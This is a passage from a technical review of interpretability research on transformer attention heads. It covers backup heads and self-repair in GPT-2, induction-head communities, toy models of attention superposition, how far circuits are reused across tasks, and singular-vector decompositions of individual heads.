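Here $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the losses from removing head A alone and head B alone, and $L_{AB}$ is the loss from removing both. With more than two heads, there are also interactions among three or more. Gong and colleagues showed that when a set of heads is removed, the change in another head's effect is exactly the sum of all its interactions with that set, so there is no need to compute them one by one.

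They tested the method on the eight known backups in GPT-2 Small, among 141 candidate heads. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model (0.5 is chance). When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, the score fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name-movers in particular rather than to damage in general.

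With the name-movers removed, holding the method's top eight heads at their intact outputs lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups. Some heads outside the original list therefore probably contribute to the repair, which would mean that even the 26-head circuit is incomplete.

The evidence from other cases is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with a direct measure of repair in twelve further tests covering four kinds of head. The rank correlation was positive in eleven of them but averaged only 0.12. They also used their method to add heads to induction circuits in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. The added heads did better than random ones in all eight models, but better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

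Self-repair, also known as the Hydra effect, has other causes besides backup heads. Some heads lower the logit of a word that earlier layers have already made likely. If an ablation weakens the earlier prediction, these heads have less to suppress, so the final prediction changes less than expected. Layer normalisation can also compensate, since removing a large output shrinks the residual stream and the rescaling step then amplifies what is left. So a small loss after an ablation does not by itself show that the model contains a second copy of the mechanism. In the indirect-object circuit, Gong and colleagues ruled out rescaling as the main explanation by holding the scale fixed and finding that the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance.

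### A community of heads that copies text

Backups are easiest to find when researchers already know the main circuit. Richard Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, instead grouped heads using only the model's weights, without choosing a behaviour first.

The grouping relies on a score that Elhage and colleagues introduced for pairs of heads. Let $W$ be the matrix through which an earlier head writes to the residual stream, and $R$ the matrix through which a later head reads from it. The coupling coefficient is

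$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is zero if the later head reads none of the directions that the earlier head writes to. It reaches one only if each head uses a single direction and the two directions are the same. For randomly oriented heads, $C^2$ averages $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream.

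The output of an earlier head can enter a later head's queries, keys or values, which gives 28,512 possible links among the heads of GPT-2 Small. Wang kept the 1,051 links that were unusually strong compared with others of the same kind and the same distance between layers. A standard algorithm for finding densely linked groups then divided this network into five communities of 19 to 38 heads. One community, with 30 heads, contained all five of the model's recognised induction heads and two of the three name-movers from the indirect-object circuit. The boundaries varied when Wang reran the algorithm with different random seeds, but the five induction heads stayed together in all ten runs.

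Wang tested what this community does by giving the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can't predict random tokens the first time, so any improvement on the second pass must come from copying. Wang mean-ablated various sets of heads and measured how much of the improvement disappeared. The controls were random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Heads removed from GPT-2 Small | Number of heads | Copying lost | Copying lost with random heads (median) |
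|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Remaining heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| L4H11 and the remaining 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Removing L4H11 alone does little damage to copying, although this head has the strongest link into the keys of every induction head. Removing the 24 remaining heads also does little, and removing one of the five random control sets does more damage (36.1%). But removing L4H11 and the 24 together reduces copying by 72.9%, almost five times the sum of the two separate losses. The most likely explanation is that some of the 24 can supply the same information about preceding tokens as L4H11, though the experiment does not identify which ones.

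The five induction heads and the other 25 show the opposite pattern. The losses from removing each group separately add up to 133.7%, well above the 94.7% loss from removing all 30 heads together. This would be expected if the two groups work in series. Induction heads that no longer receive information about preceding tokens have little to match, so removing them does less additional harm. Joint ablations can help distinguish heads that substitute for each other from heads that depend on each other, which a ranked list of single heads cannot do.

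Wang repeated the experiment in five other models, including some from Pythia, a family of open research models. The table gives the share of copying lost, using newly drawn controls for GPT-2 Small. A loss above 100% means the model predicted the repeated tokens worse than when they first appeared.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Random, same layers | Random, outside community |
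|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The clearest evidence for redundancy comes from GPT-2 Medium. Its five strongest induction heads account for only 4.7% of copying, while a community of 47 heads accounts for 93.4% and random sets account for 2%. The GPT-Neo result, which Wang presents as a caveat, is uninformative because removing random heads does nearly as much damage. In GPT-2 Large, the community is a quarter of all heads, and removing it also makes the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

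Pythia-2.8B's community, at 443 of 1,024 heads, is too large for a separate control with the same number of heads in each layer. Half of the layer-matched control came from the community, which explains its 90.5% result. The other control is more impressive than it looks, since removing 443 heads from outside the community reduced copying by only 2.9%. Still, a group of 443 heads is hardly a component in the same sense as a previous-token head.

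The low figures also depend on using only five heads. A model with more heads can have more induction heads, so the top five can leave out many of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of copying in Pythia models, counted 25 heads with the typical induction attention pattern in Pythia-1.4B, all of which belonged to a core shared by the circuits for more and less frequent tokens. Some of the "redundancy" in larger models may therefore just be additional induction heads, which a longer list would include.

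Wang also found that copying depends on very few directions in the residual stream. Deleting two directions from GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream at every layer, chosen because many heads use them and they carry information about position, reduced copying by 92.3%. Deleting two random directions reduced it by 0.2%. But deleting the chosen directions also harmed predictions on ordinary text more than removing the whole community did, and in the Pythia models it ruined the predictions altogether. A computation that involves dozens of heads may depend on only a few directions, but other computations use those directions too.

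### Two toy models of attention superposition

In all these cases of redundancy, at least some heads can perform the whole operation alone. Attention superposition is a different possibility, in which several heads perform an operation only together, and each also takes part in other operations. Even a complete list of important heads would then be misleading, because its entries would not correspond to the operations.

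Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) explores this idea with a toy task. The task builds on the problem with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", where a head that attends to "keep" promotes both "mind" and "bay" after either "in" or "at". A small model must learn many such patterns (skip-trigrams), all with the same earlier token. The researchers at first took the model's success as a sign of superposition, because the patterns seemed to need more heads than the model had.

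A later analysis of a version with two heads found a simpler solution. In terms of the "keep" example, one head attends to the current word and promotes the ending that would be right if "keep" had come earlier, which is "mind" at "in" and "bay" at "at". The other head cancels this promotion unless "keep" did come earlier. When "keep" is present, the second head can attend to it and write nothing. Otherwise, it can attend to the current word and write the opposite of the first head's output.

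How important the second head appears in an ablation depends on the test sentences. Removing it changes nothing if they all contain "keep", but if some do not, the model starts to predict "mind" after every "in".

Both heads have jobs that can be described, so this is arguably not superposition. Anthropic's researchers came to see it as closer to building a complex feature from simpler ones. They had assumed that the natural unit was a skip-trigram, but the model divided the task differently. A computation can therefore look spread across heads simply because researchers started with the wrong list of parts.

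Other divisions of labour are harder to work out by studying one head at a time. Suppose the next token depends on two earlier ones, each drawn from 1, 2, 3 and 4, and every pair has its own answer. One head attends to a 2 if there is one, and otherwise to a 3, a 4 or a 1, in that order. The other head uses the reverse order. If the text contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3, which it does only when there is no 2, so it promotes the answers for 3 paired with 3, 4 or 1. The second head attends to 4, which it does only when there is no 1, so it promotes the answers for 4 paired with 4, 3 or 2. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads promote. Two-head models trained on this task usually learn such reversed orders, although one head with at least four dimensions could solve it alone.

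A later toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), comes closer to superposition in the original sense. The researchers generated data with five artificial attention heads, each with its own pattern $A_i$ and OV matrix $W_i$, and treated these as the true operations. The trained model had to reproduce their combined output with only two heads. It did so by learning a mixing matrix $M$, which it applied to both the patterns and the OV matrices. Before the final nonlinear step, its output is therefore

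$$\sum_{h=1}^{2}\Big(\sum_i M_{hi}A_i\Big)X\Big(\sum_j M_{hj}W_j\Big)=\sum_{i,j}(m_i\cdot m_j)\,A_iXW_j$$

where $m_i$ is the column of $M$ for operation $i$, a vector with two entries. The terms with $i=j$ are the operations the model should perform. The others are interference, in which the pattern of one operation combines with the OV matrix of another. The interference would vanish if the five vectors were all at right angles, but a plane has room for only two such directions. The model has to tolerate some overlap, as in the superposition of features.

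The trained model spread the five operations across the plane in a regular arrangement that strongly resembled those in earlier toy models of superposition in neurons. This happened only when the OV matrices were sparse, meaning most of their entries were zero. With sparse matrices, the unwanted terms affect fewer entries of the output, which probably makes the overlap less harmful.

This shows that two heads can store five operations in overlapping form, but the researchers had put the five operations there themselves. The model also received the attention patterns as inputs instead of computing them from queries and keys. Anthropic asked readers to treat the result like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues nevertheless write in *Progress on Attention* that this toy model was part of the reason attention superposition became one of the company's interpretability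 team's priorities.

### Independent computations on shared heads

In the experiments on real language models, nobody knows in advance what the correct units are. A head that seems to do several unrelated things may really do so, it may be part of a larger circuit, or researchers may have divided the computation badly. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, describes an experiment designed to avoid this uncertainty.

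The researchers trained transformers on sequences generated by several independent hidden processes. For example, two machines might each change state at every step, with each token depending on the states of both. To predict the next token, a model has to estimate each machine's state and update the two estimates separately. The researchers could work out the ideal updates mathematically, so they knew the target computation exactly.

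The trained models represented the hidden processes in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, but the heads were not cleanly divided among the processes. Some specialised in one process, some combined with other heads to update a single process, and some contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the statistics of the processes, the number of heads and the course of training.

The explanation follows from the way an attention layer adds up its heads. Let $P_f$ be the projection onto the subspace for process $f$. The task determines only the sum

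$$\sum_{h} A^hX\,W_V^hW_O^hP_f$$

and not the contribution of any one head. If an update needs equal amounts of information from the two preceding tokens, for example, one head can split its attention evenly between them, or two heads can attend to one token each. The loss is the same in both cases. The same head can also write to the subspaces of two processes without mixing them up, since the subspaces do not overlap.

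The paper introduces a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines the attention patterns of all heads with what their OV parts write to a given subspace. This measure recovered the predicted computation even when individual attention patterns were illegible.

This result challenges the idea that heads are natural units more strongly than redundancy does. Independent features did not lead to independent heads, even though the correct division was known and simple. But the processes were artificial, and ordinary text may put different pressures on a model. The experiment shows that a transformer can organise its heads this way, but not how often language models do.

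### The case that some heads do one job

Chris Olah, a co-author of the early work on circuits and induction heads, defended a more favourable view of heads in an online discussion with other researchers. He thinks that induction is at least the primary job of most induction heads, and that previous-token heads are even clearer examples of heads with one job. His main evidence came from looking at what these heads do on many random samples of text, which he said he had not done rigorously.

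Olah also distinguished between a head that does several things and a head whose single function has been described inaccurately. He imagined a neuron that researchers think detects golden retrievers but that actually detects floppy, U-shaped ears in several breeds. The neuron still does only one thing. Similarly, an induction head that matches several preceding tokens, or matches similar words as well as identical ones, doesn't necessarily have a second function.

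He did not deny that attention superposition occurs. Based on toy models, he expected the most important operations to get their own heads if the model has enough capacity, and less important ones to increasingly share heads. He argued that a head that mainly does one job is still useful for studying circuits because its other jobs interfere only mildly.

This view fits the finding that copying in several models depends heavily on a few induction heads. It is also compatible with the estimate by Krzyzanowski and others that only about a tenth of the heads in GPT-2 Small do just one thing, since Olah was talking about two of the best-known types of head. If he is right, research on circuits has concentrated on the heads that are easiest to understand, and we can infer little about the others from its success with these.

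### What heads do across ordinary text

Checking Olah's impression requires looking at how a head behaves on all kinds of text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this, built at Anthropic and used on Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from 2024. The tool shows where a head attends across a large sample of text and which features account for its attention and output. The paper's four case studies gave quite different results.

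The induction heads support Olah's distinction. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. In a poem, one middle-layer head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its QK part matched the rhyme, and its OV part copied the line break, as a literal induction head would. Other heads matched translations, opposites or corresponding positions in two lists. This looser matching is still recognisably induction, but a benchmark of repeated random tokens would miss it.

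A second head clearly has more than one function. Earlier work had identified it as one of the heads that track the width of a line of text, which it does by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also attends between the two tokens of a year (1776 becomes "1" and "776") and between the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for these three behaviours, which together account for most of what Luger and colleagues saw it do. Researchers who ablated it on a line-breaking task would have classed it as a line-width head. The head attends strongly between the tokens of a year only for years from 1000 to 1986, and this limit is unexplained.

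A third head had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text it appears to have a broader role, finding the content that is about to become relevant and copying it. The same mechanism works for sentiment labels and the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues guess that this is all a single job, but they are not fully convinced, partly because they lack a description precise enough to test on every example.

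The fourth head remains only partly understood. In 185 sentences that each listed a country and five cities, one of them outside that country, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city 98% of the time. This follows from the head's weights, which make a country's query point away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and leave it close to neutral towards other cities. Yet many of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text did not obviously fit this rule, and some had nothing to do with places.

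Luger and colleagues also argue that a head with several jobs is not evidence of attention superposition. A neuron writes to only one direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart, which is superposition. A head can write to many directions, so it can do several jobs and keep the results separate without help from other heads. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head is a case of attention superposition.

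Luger and colleagues suspect that real models do spread some operations over several heads, but said in May 2026 that they knew of no confirmed example in a large language model. The line-breaking heads produce a complex behaviour together, but they do not qualify because each is interpretable by itself. A convincing case would be a behaviour that makes little sense in any single head and becomes clear only when researchers look at several at once. The lack of one is weak evidence that none exist, because Luger and colleagues have so far studied attention between one pair of tokens at a time. That method would hide any rule of the form "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B", which is the kind of rule the two-head toy models rely on.

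## Whether the same heads serve different tasks

Reuse, in the strict sense, means that one head does the same job in two tasks. Being on two lists of important heads is not enough to show this, because general-purpose heads are on many lists whatever they do, and a head may also do two unrelated jobs. For example, the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 also responds to years, so it could turn up in searches for both line-breaking heads and date heads.

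Evidence that a head is reused therefore has to show more than its importance in both tasks. The head should also attend to tokens by the same rule in both, write the same kind of information, and have the same effect on later heads.

### Copying names and copying colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) is the founding study of reuse. It compares the indirect-object task with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. In Colored Objects, the model is given a description of, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to say what colour the pencil is. A solved example comes first to prompt the model to answer with a colour.

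The researchers found the heads by path patching, a form of activation patching. It holds all later heads at their usual outputs, so any change in the logits reflects the patched head's direct effect. They then worked backwards, looking for earlier heads that affect the queries or values of the heads already found.

The indirect-object circuit has the same kinds of heads as in GPT-2 Small, and the colour circuit differs from it mainly in the middle step. The indirect-object circuit uses inhibition heads at that step to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. The colour circuit instead uses three "content gatherer" heads, which steer the mover heads towards the right colour by bringing information about the object the question refers to to the final position. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from about 50% to 35%, roughly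 what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

The top 2% of heads at each stage came to 32 heads across the indirect-object and colour circuits, and 25 of them (78%) were in both. Only the indirect-object circuit used the three inhibition heads and a negative mover, and only the colour circuit used the three content gatherers.

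Merullo and colleagues also checked what the shared heads do. The main movers attend to names in one task and to colours in the other, and in both tasks, the more they attend to a word, the more they raise its logit. The evidence meets the strict definition of reuse for these heads.

### Repairing the colour circuit

GPT-2 Medium answered 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, and its wrong answers were always one of the other two colours in the question. The three inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and slightly hurt performance. The researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend equally to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

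The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to two wrong answers was bound to help.

The response of the mover heads, which the researchers did not alter directly, is more informative. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. The link between inhibition heads and movers therefore seems to work the same way for colours as for names. But the intact model does not use that link well for colours, so the experiment shows only that the inhibition heads could serve both tasks.

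### How much overlap to expect by chance

If two lists contain $n_A$ and $n_B$ heads drawn at random from a model with $N$ heads, each head on the first list has a probability of $n_B/N$ of being on the second. The expected overlap is therefore

$$\mathrm{E}[\text{overlap}]=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{N}$$

Two random sets of 26 heads from the 144 in GPT-2 Small share $26\times 26/144\approx 4.7$ heads on average, and share ten or more about 0.5% of the time. The circuits in GPT-2 Medium contain 29 and 28 heads. Random sets of those sizes would share 2.1 heads on average, but the circuits share 25.

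This baseline is too lenient, because important heads are not a random sample. Suppose both lists of 26 come from the same six layers of GPT-2 Small, which contain 72 heads. The expected overlap doubles to 9.4. If five of those heads are also general-purpose heads that any search would find, the two lists share an average of 11.6 heads, made up of these five and about $21\times 21/67\approx 6.6$ others. Two lists drawn at random from the whole model would share 11 or more heads less than once in 800 tries, but in this example an overlap of that size would not be evidence of reuse. A fair baseline has to match the heads' layers and their general importance.

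Tasks can share many heads because those heads are important in general. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports this for six tasks and five models, using circuits that included whole MLP layers as well as heads. For most tasks, removing the task's circuit did more damage than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers, which is the usual control. But removing a different task's circuit did almost as much damage. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another.

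Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. The 78% in GPT-2 Medium is the same measure. With the first search method, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Circuits the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, so the choice of method affected which components were found more than the choice of task did.

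These results are more informative about MLP layers than about heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers make up about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit, and the few heads common to all the tasks had general-purpose roles. Still, the study suggests that the circuit for an unrelated task is a better control than random heads.

Merullo and colleagues made such a comparison by tracing two more circuits in GPT-2 Medium, one for choosing a year later than a given year and one for naming a country's capital. The year circuit has 18 components and shares four with the colour circuit and three with the indirect-object circuit. The capital circuit has 16 and shares four with each. These shares of 17% to 25% are far below 78%, but the 78% leaves out MLP layers, which make up half or more of the components in these two circuits. Counting only heads, the year circuit shares four of its nine with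 the colour circuit and three with the indirect-object circuit, and the capital circuit shares four of its seven with each. Related tasks still share more than unrelated ones, but the gap is smaller than the published percentages suggest.

The capital task also shows that it can be hard to tell whether two jobs are the same. The shared mover heads attend to "France" and promote "Paris", a word that is not in the prompt. If earlier MLP layers have already added "Paris" to the residual stream at the "France" position, the heads are copying, as they do with names and colours. If not, they are looking up a fact, which is a different job. The output of these heads depends heavily on the early MLP layers, which suggests copying but does not prove it.

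The researchers picked Colored Objects because it seemed to need the same strategy as the indirect-object task, so 78% is not an estimate of how much reuse is typical.

### Different lists, same mechanism

A small overlap between lists of top heads can also hide reuse. In two larger models, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the ten indirect-object heads in GPT-2 XL, four movers and one negative mover, did the same job on the colour task without ranking in its top ten.

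*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines the same problem using 75 circuits for a single task. Five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence of unrelated words. The researchers divided the words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, added a fifth condition that mixed the bands, and searched each model for a circuit three times in each condition. The search removed connections between components one by one and kept those whose removal changed the output by more than a set amount.

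Circuits for rare words were larger in the four bigger models, and circuits for different bands overlapped less than circuits for the same band. But overlap was low even within a band, when only the sample of words changed (see table). The table's last two columns cover the connections found in all five conditions (the strict core) and those found in only one.

| Model | Jaccard overlap, same band | Jaccard overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy kept by the strict core | Benefit of one-condition connections that carries over to other conditions |
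|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% | 97% |

Adding the connections found only for rare words to the core helped almost as much with common words as with rare ones, which suggests that these connections do nothing special for rare words. By themselves they achieved nothing, and only about 1% of them turned up in all three searches. In every model except the smallest, a looser core, made of the connections found in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core had lost. This looser core contains the familiar copying mechanism of previous-token heads and induction heads.

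The likely explanation is redundancy. When two routes can do the same work, the search can delete either one, and small differences in the input determine which one it keeps. Larger models have more alternative routes, which would explain why their circuits overlap least.

The method can detect separate mechanisms where they exist. The researchers trained small transformers on a task in which one cue meant copying from the prompt and another meant answering from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall from the table depended on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

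The circuits for different bands are not perfectly interchangeable, though. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. In a smaller test on subject-verb agreement, connections again carried over well between bands, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

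Researchers can't count a model's mechanisms by counting the circuits they find, because another search can always return another circuit. A difference between two circuits means little until someone tests whether each one works in the other's conditions. The count also depends on whether researchers compare components or the connections between them. Keeping every outgoing connection of the components in Pythia-1.4B's strict core, instead of only the selected connections, raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. Researchers who compared only components could therefore conclude that the core was nearly the whole circuit, even though most of the circuit's connections were missing.

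Something similar may happen with tasks that differ in meaning. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines heads that make a model favour material from its prompt. Searches based on different semantic relations returned different lists of heads, but the lists repeatedly included a common group whose effect carried over from one relation to another.

### Related reasoning tasks in Vicuna-33B

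Most of this evidence comes from small models and simple tasks. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traces circuits for eight tasks in Vicuna-33B, a chat model with 3,120 heads. In three of the tasks, a typical prompt states what several people own and ends with a sentence such as "So Mary has a kind of". If Mary owns a dog, the model has to find the dog and then answer "animal". Two other tasks include a negation ("Mary does not have"), and the remaining three have yes-or-no answers.

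Circuits for the same kind of task had the same overall structure. At least six heads had the same role in all three affirmative completion tasks. Two random lists of 15 heads from this model would share 0.07 heads on average, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the overlap. A plausible explanation is that all eight tasks require the model to match a person in the question with a person in the prompt, so some of the same heads should recur.

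The heads that produce the final answer did not recur. Ni and colleagues say this is because they retrieve different attributes, such as a country or a category. That does not explain the two negated tasks, where the model only has to repeat an item from the prompt, a city in one and an object in the other. The circuits for these two tasks share the four heads that guide the final step but none of the final heads, of which one circuit has six and the other three. In GPT-2 Medium, by contrast, the same movers copied both names and colours. Perhaps a model with many more heads has enough to use separate ones for different kinds of word.

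A few heads are on the lists for several tasks but play different roles in them. L24H27 attends to a person in one affirmative task and to the word "not" in both negated tasks. L19H28 attends to the person in one affirmative task and to the item in the other two. A simple count of shared heads would include both as reuse.

The best evidence of reuse in Vicuna-33B comes from four heads, two that respond to true statements and two that respond to false ones. On 330 yes-or-no questions that the model had answered correctly, researchers switched off the appropriate pair and forced the other pair to be active, which reduced accuracy from 100% to 60%. A small classifier trained only on the attention strengths of these four heads reached 87% on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another and 86% on a set of factual statements, where guessing would give 50%. The heads therefore carry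 similar information well outside the tasks used to find them, although the classifier does not show that the model relies on them there.

### The same head under different instructions

A stricter test keeps the content of the prompt fixed and changes only the task. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about the arrows between points A, B and C, and varied which fact they asked about. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they also edited an early internal state without changing the instruction, so that the model answered as if the instruction had named a different fact.

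After the edit, the same heads responded to a different fact. This could count as a new function, or as the same function of passing on whichever fact the task requires. The effect on later heads is easier to interpret. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett estimated how a change in one head's output alters a later head, with and without the edit. Using the estimate for the matching condition instead of the average of the two reduced the squared prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma, but by only 5.0% in Qwen. So the effect of a given output depends heavily on the task in Gemma, but stays mostly the same in Qwen.

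Heads may be more consistent when only the wording of a task changes. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that, on average, 73% of the heads that represent a given task are the same under two styles of prompt and that they produce the same outputs. It also warns that a head that serves different tasks may often produce a different output for each.

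### Reuse and natural components

Some heads have jobs that researchers can describe without mentioning a particular task. The mover heads in GPT-2 Medium and the truth heads in Vicuna-33B are good evidence against the most pessimistic view of circuit research, which is that a model uses separate components for every task and researchers can learn nothing about one circuit by studying another.

It is less clear that individual heads are reused. In GPT-2 XL, the most important heads for the two tasks play the same roles but are not the same individual heads. Reuse may also partly reflect a shortage of heads. A small model may use one mover head for both names and colours because it has few heads available, and the falling overlap from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-2 XL fits this explanation. That trend is only suggestive, since the comparison in the larger models covered just the ten strongest heads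 at the last step. If the trend holds, the division of a model into heads that serve many tasks would depend on how many heads its designers gave it.

All of these studies also look for reuse within one trained model at a time. Every task in such a model uses the same weights, so a head that serves ten tasks could still have its role because of the random initial weights. Repeated use shows that the model depends on the head, but testing whether training would produce such a head again requires a second training run.

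## Other ways to divide up attention

Comparing heads between two training runs only makes sense if heads are the right units to compare, and training may not divide a model's work into the heads its designers defined. Researchers have proposed units smaller than a head, units that span several heads, and replacement layers with thousands of heads where the original has a dozen. These units are often easier to describe than heads, but most only approximate what the model computes, whereas the heads' outputs add up to it exactly.

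### Directions inside a head

Researchers can split a head without training anything. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Applied to a head's QK part, $\Omega=W_QW_K^\top$, it turns the unscaled attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ into

$$x_i\,\Omega\,x_j^\top=\sum_{k=1}^{d_h}\sigma_k\,(x_iu_k)(x_jv_k)$$

Each piece pairs a direction $u_k$, which the head reads from the current token, with a direction $v_k$, which it reads from an earlier one. The singular value $\sigma_k$ gives the strength of the pair. The $u_k$ are all at right angles to each other, and so are the $v_k$. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 such pairs. The OV part splits in the same way, into directions the head reads and directions it writes.

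Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, did this for every head and MLP layer in GPT-2 Small. They gave each direction a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 and trained the masks, separately for each task, to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p\,\Vert\,p_{\text{masked}}\,\big]+\lambda\sum_k m_k$$

The first term measures how much the masked model's predictions differ from the original model's, and the second pushes as many masks as possible towards zero. The result is a short list of directions that matter for the task.

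On the indirect-object task, the masks removed 91% of the directions, and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", they removed 97%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 75%. On the third task, continuing a sentence with a larger number than the one given, they removed 95%. Ahmad and colleagues describe the effect of this removal as minimal, but the exact-match score was only 0.33. That score appears to measure how often the masked and original models give the same answer.

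They then examined L9H6, a head in the indirect-object circuit. Its seventh direction separates names, which score 3.5 on average, from action words such as "went", which score −4.4. Its 28th direction also responds to names, more strongly the first time a name appears. Its top direction responds to the first token of the text 20 to 25 times as strongly as to any other. They conclude that the head runs several independent computations at once.

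That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A head that copies names has to distinguish names from other words, and it has to attend somewhere when there is no name to copy. Many heads attend to the start of the text in that case. The three directions could therefore be parts of one job. Ahmad and colleagues also inferred these roles from how strongly tokens activate each direction, and they acknowledge not having established what each direction causes. They did intervene in the pronoun task, where changing the strength of a single direction reliably switched the prediction between "he" and "she". But such directions directly change the logits of particular words, so a large enough change was almost certain to switch the prediction.

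A model's features also have no obvious reason to line up with singular vectors, which are always at right angles to each other. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) offers an explanation based on a toy model. The model had to store more features than it had dimensions. It also had one attention head, which had to attend whenever the current token contained one chosen feature and the earlier token contained another. After training, the head had a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors matched the chosen features. The same thing happened with 20 pairs of features at once, in a model with 100 features and 50 dimensions. The features that the head used had moved to right angles with the others, which reduces interference.

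These results concern heads that respond to fewer pairs of features than they have dimensions. A head that responded to more pairs than that could not give each one its own direction, so its singular directions would have to mix features. Singular directions are therefore a promising guide to the heads in these results, but attention superposition is a theory about heads that respond to more pairs than they have dimensions.

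### One head, different signals

The same decomposition can help explain why a head attends where it does on a particular prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes ACC++, a tracing method that needs only one run of the model. Each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction of the head is a candidate signal. The method ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, then removes them one at a time, largest effect first, until the weight falls below a threshold. It treats the removed signals as the cause of the attention and repeats the procedure for the earlier heads that sent them.

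The method produces a graph of components in which each link is a signal, usually along a single direction. For indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 Small, the graphs average 85 nodes, compared with 205 for the method's predecessor. The researchers labeled the signals by giving a language model examples of text with strong activations and having it write a short description.

The name-mover head L9H9, for example, relies on different signals in different prompts. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is the second name in the pair. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair", which L9H9 uses to attend to that name. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the right answer is the first name, so that signal would not help. L9H9 relies instead on more general cues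 about parallel or repeated structure. The combined signals it receives at the final position in the two cases point in partly opposite directions.

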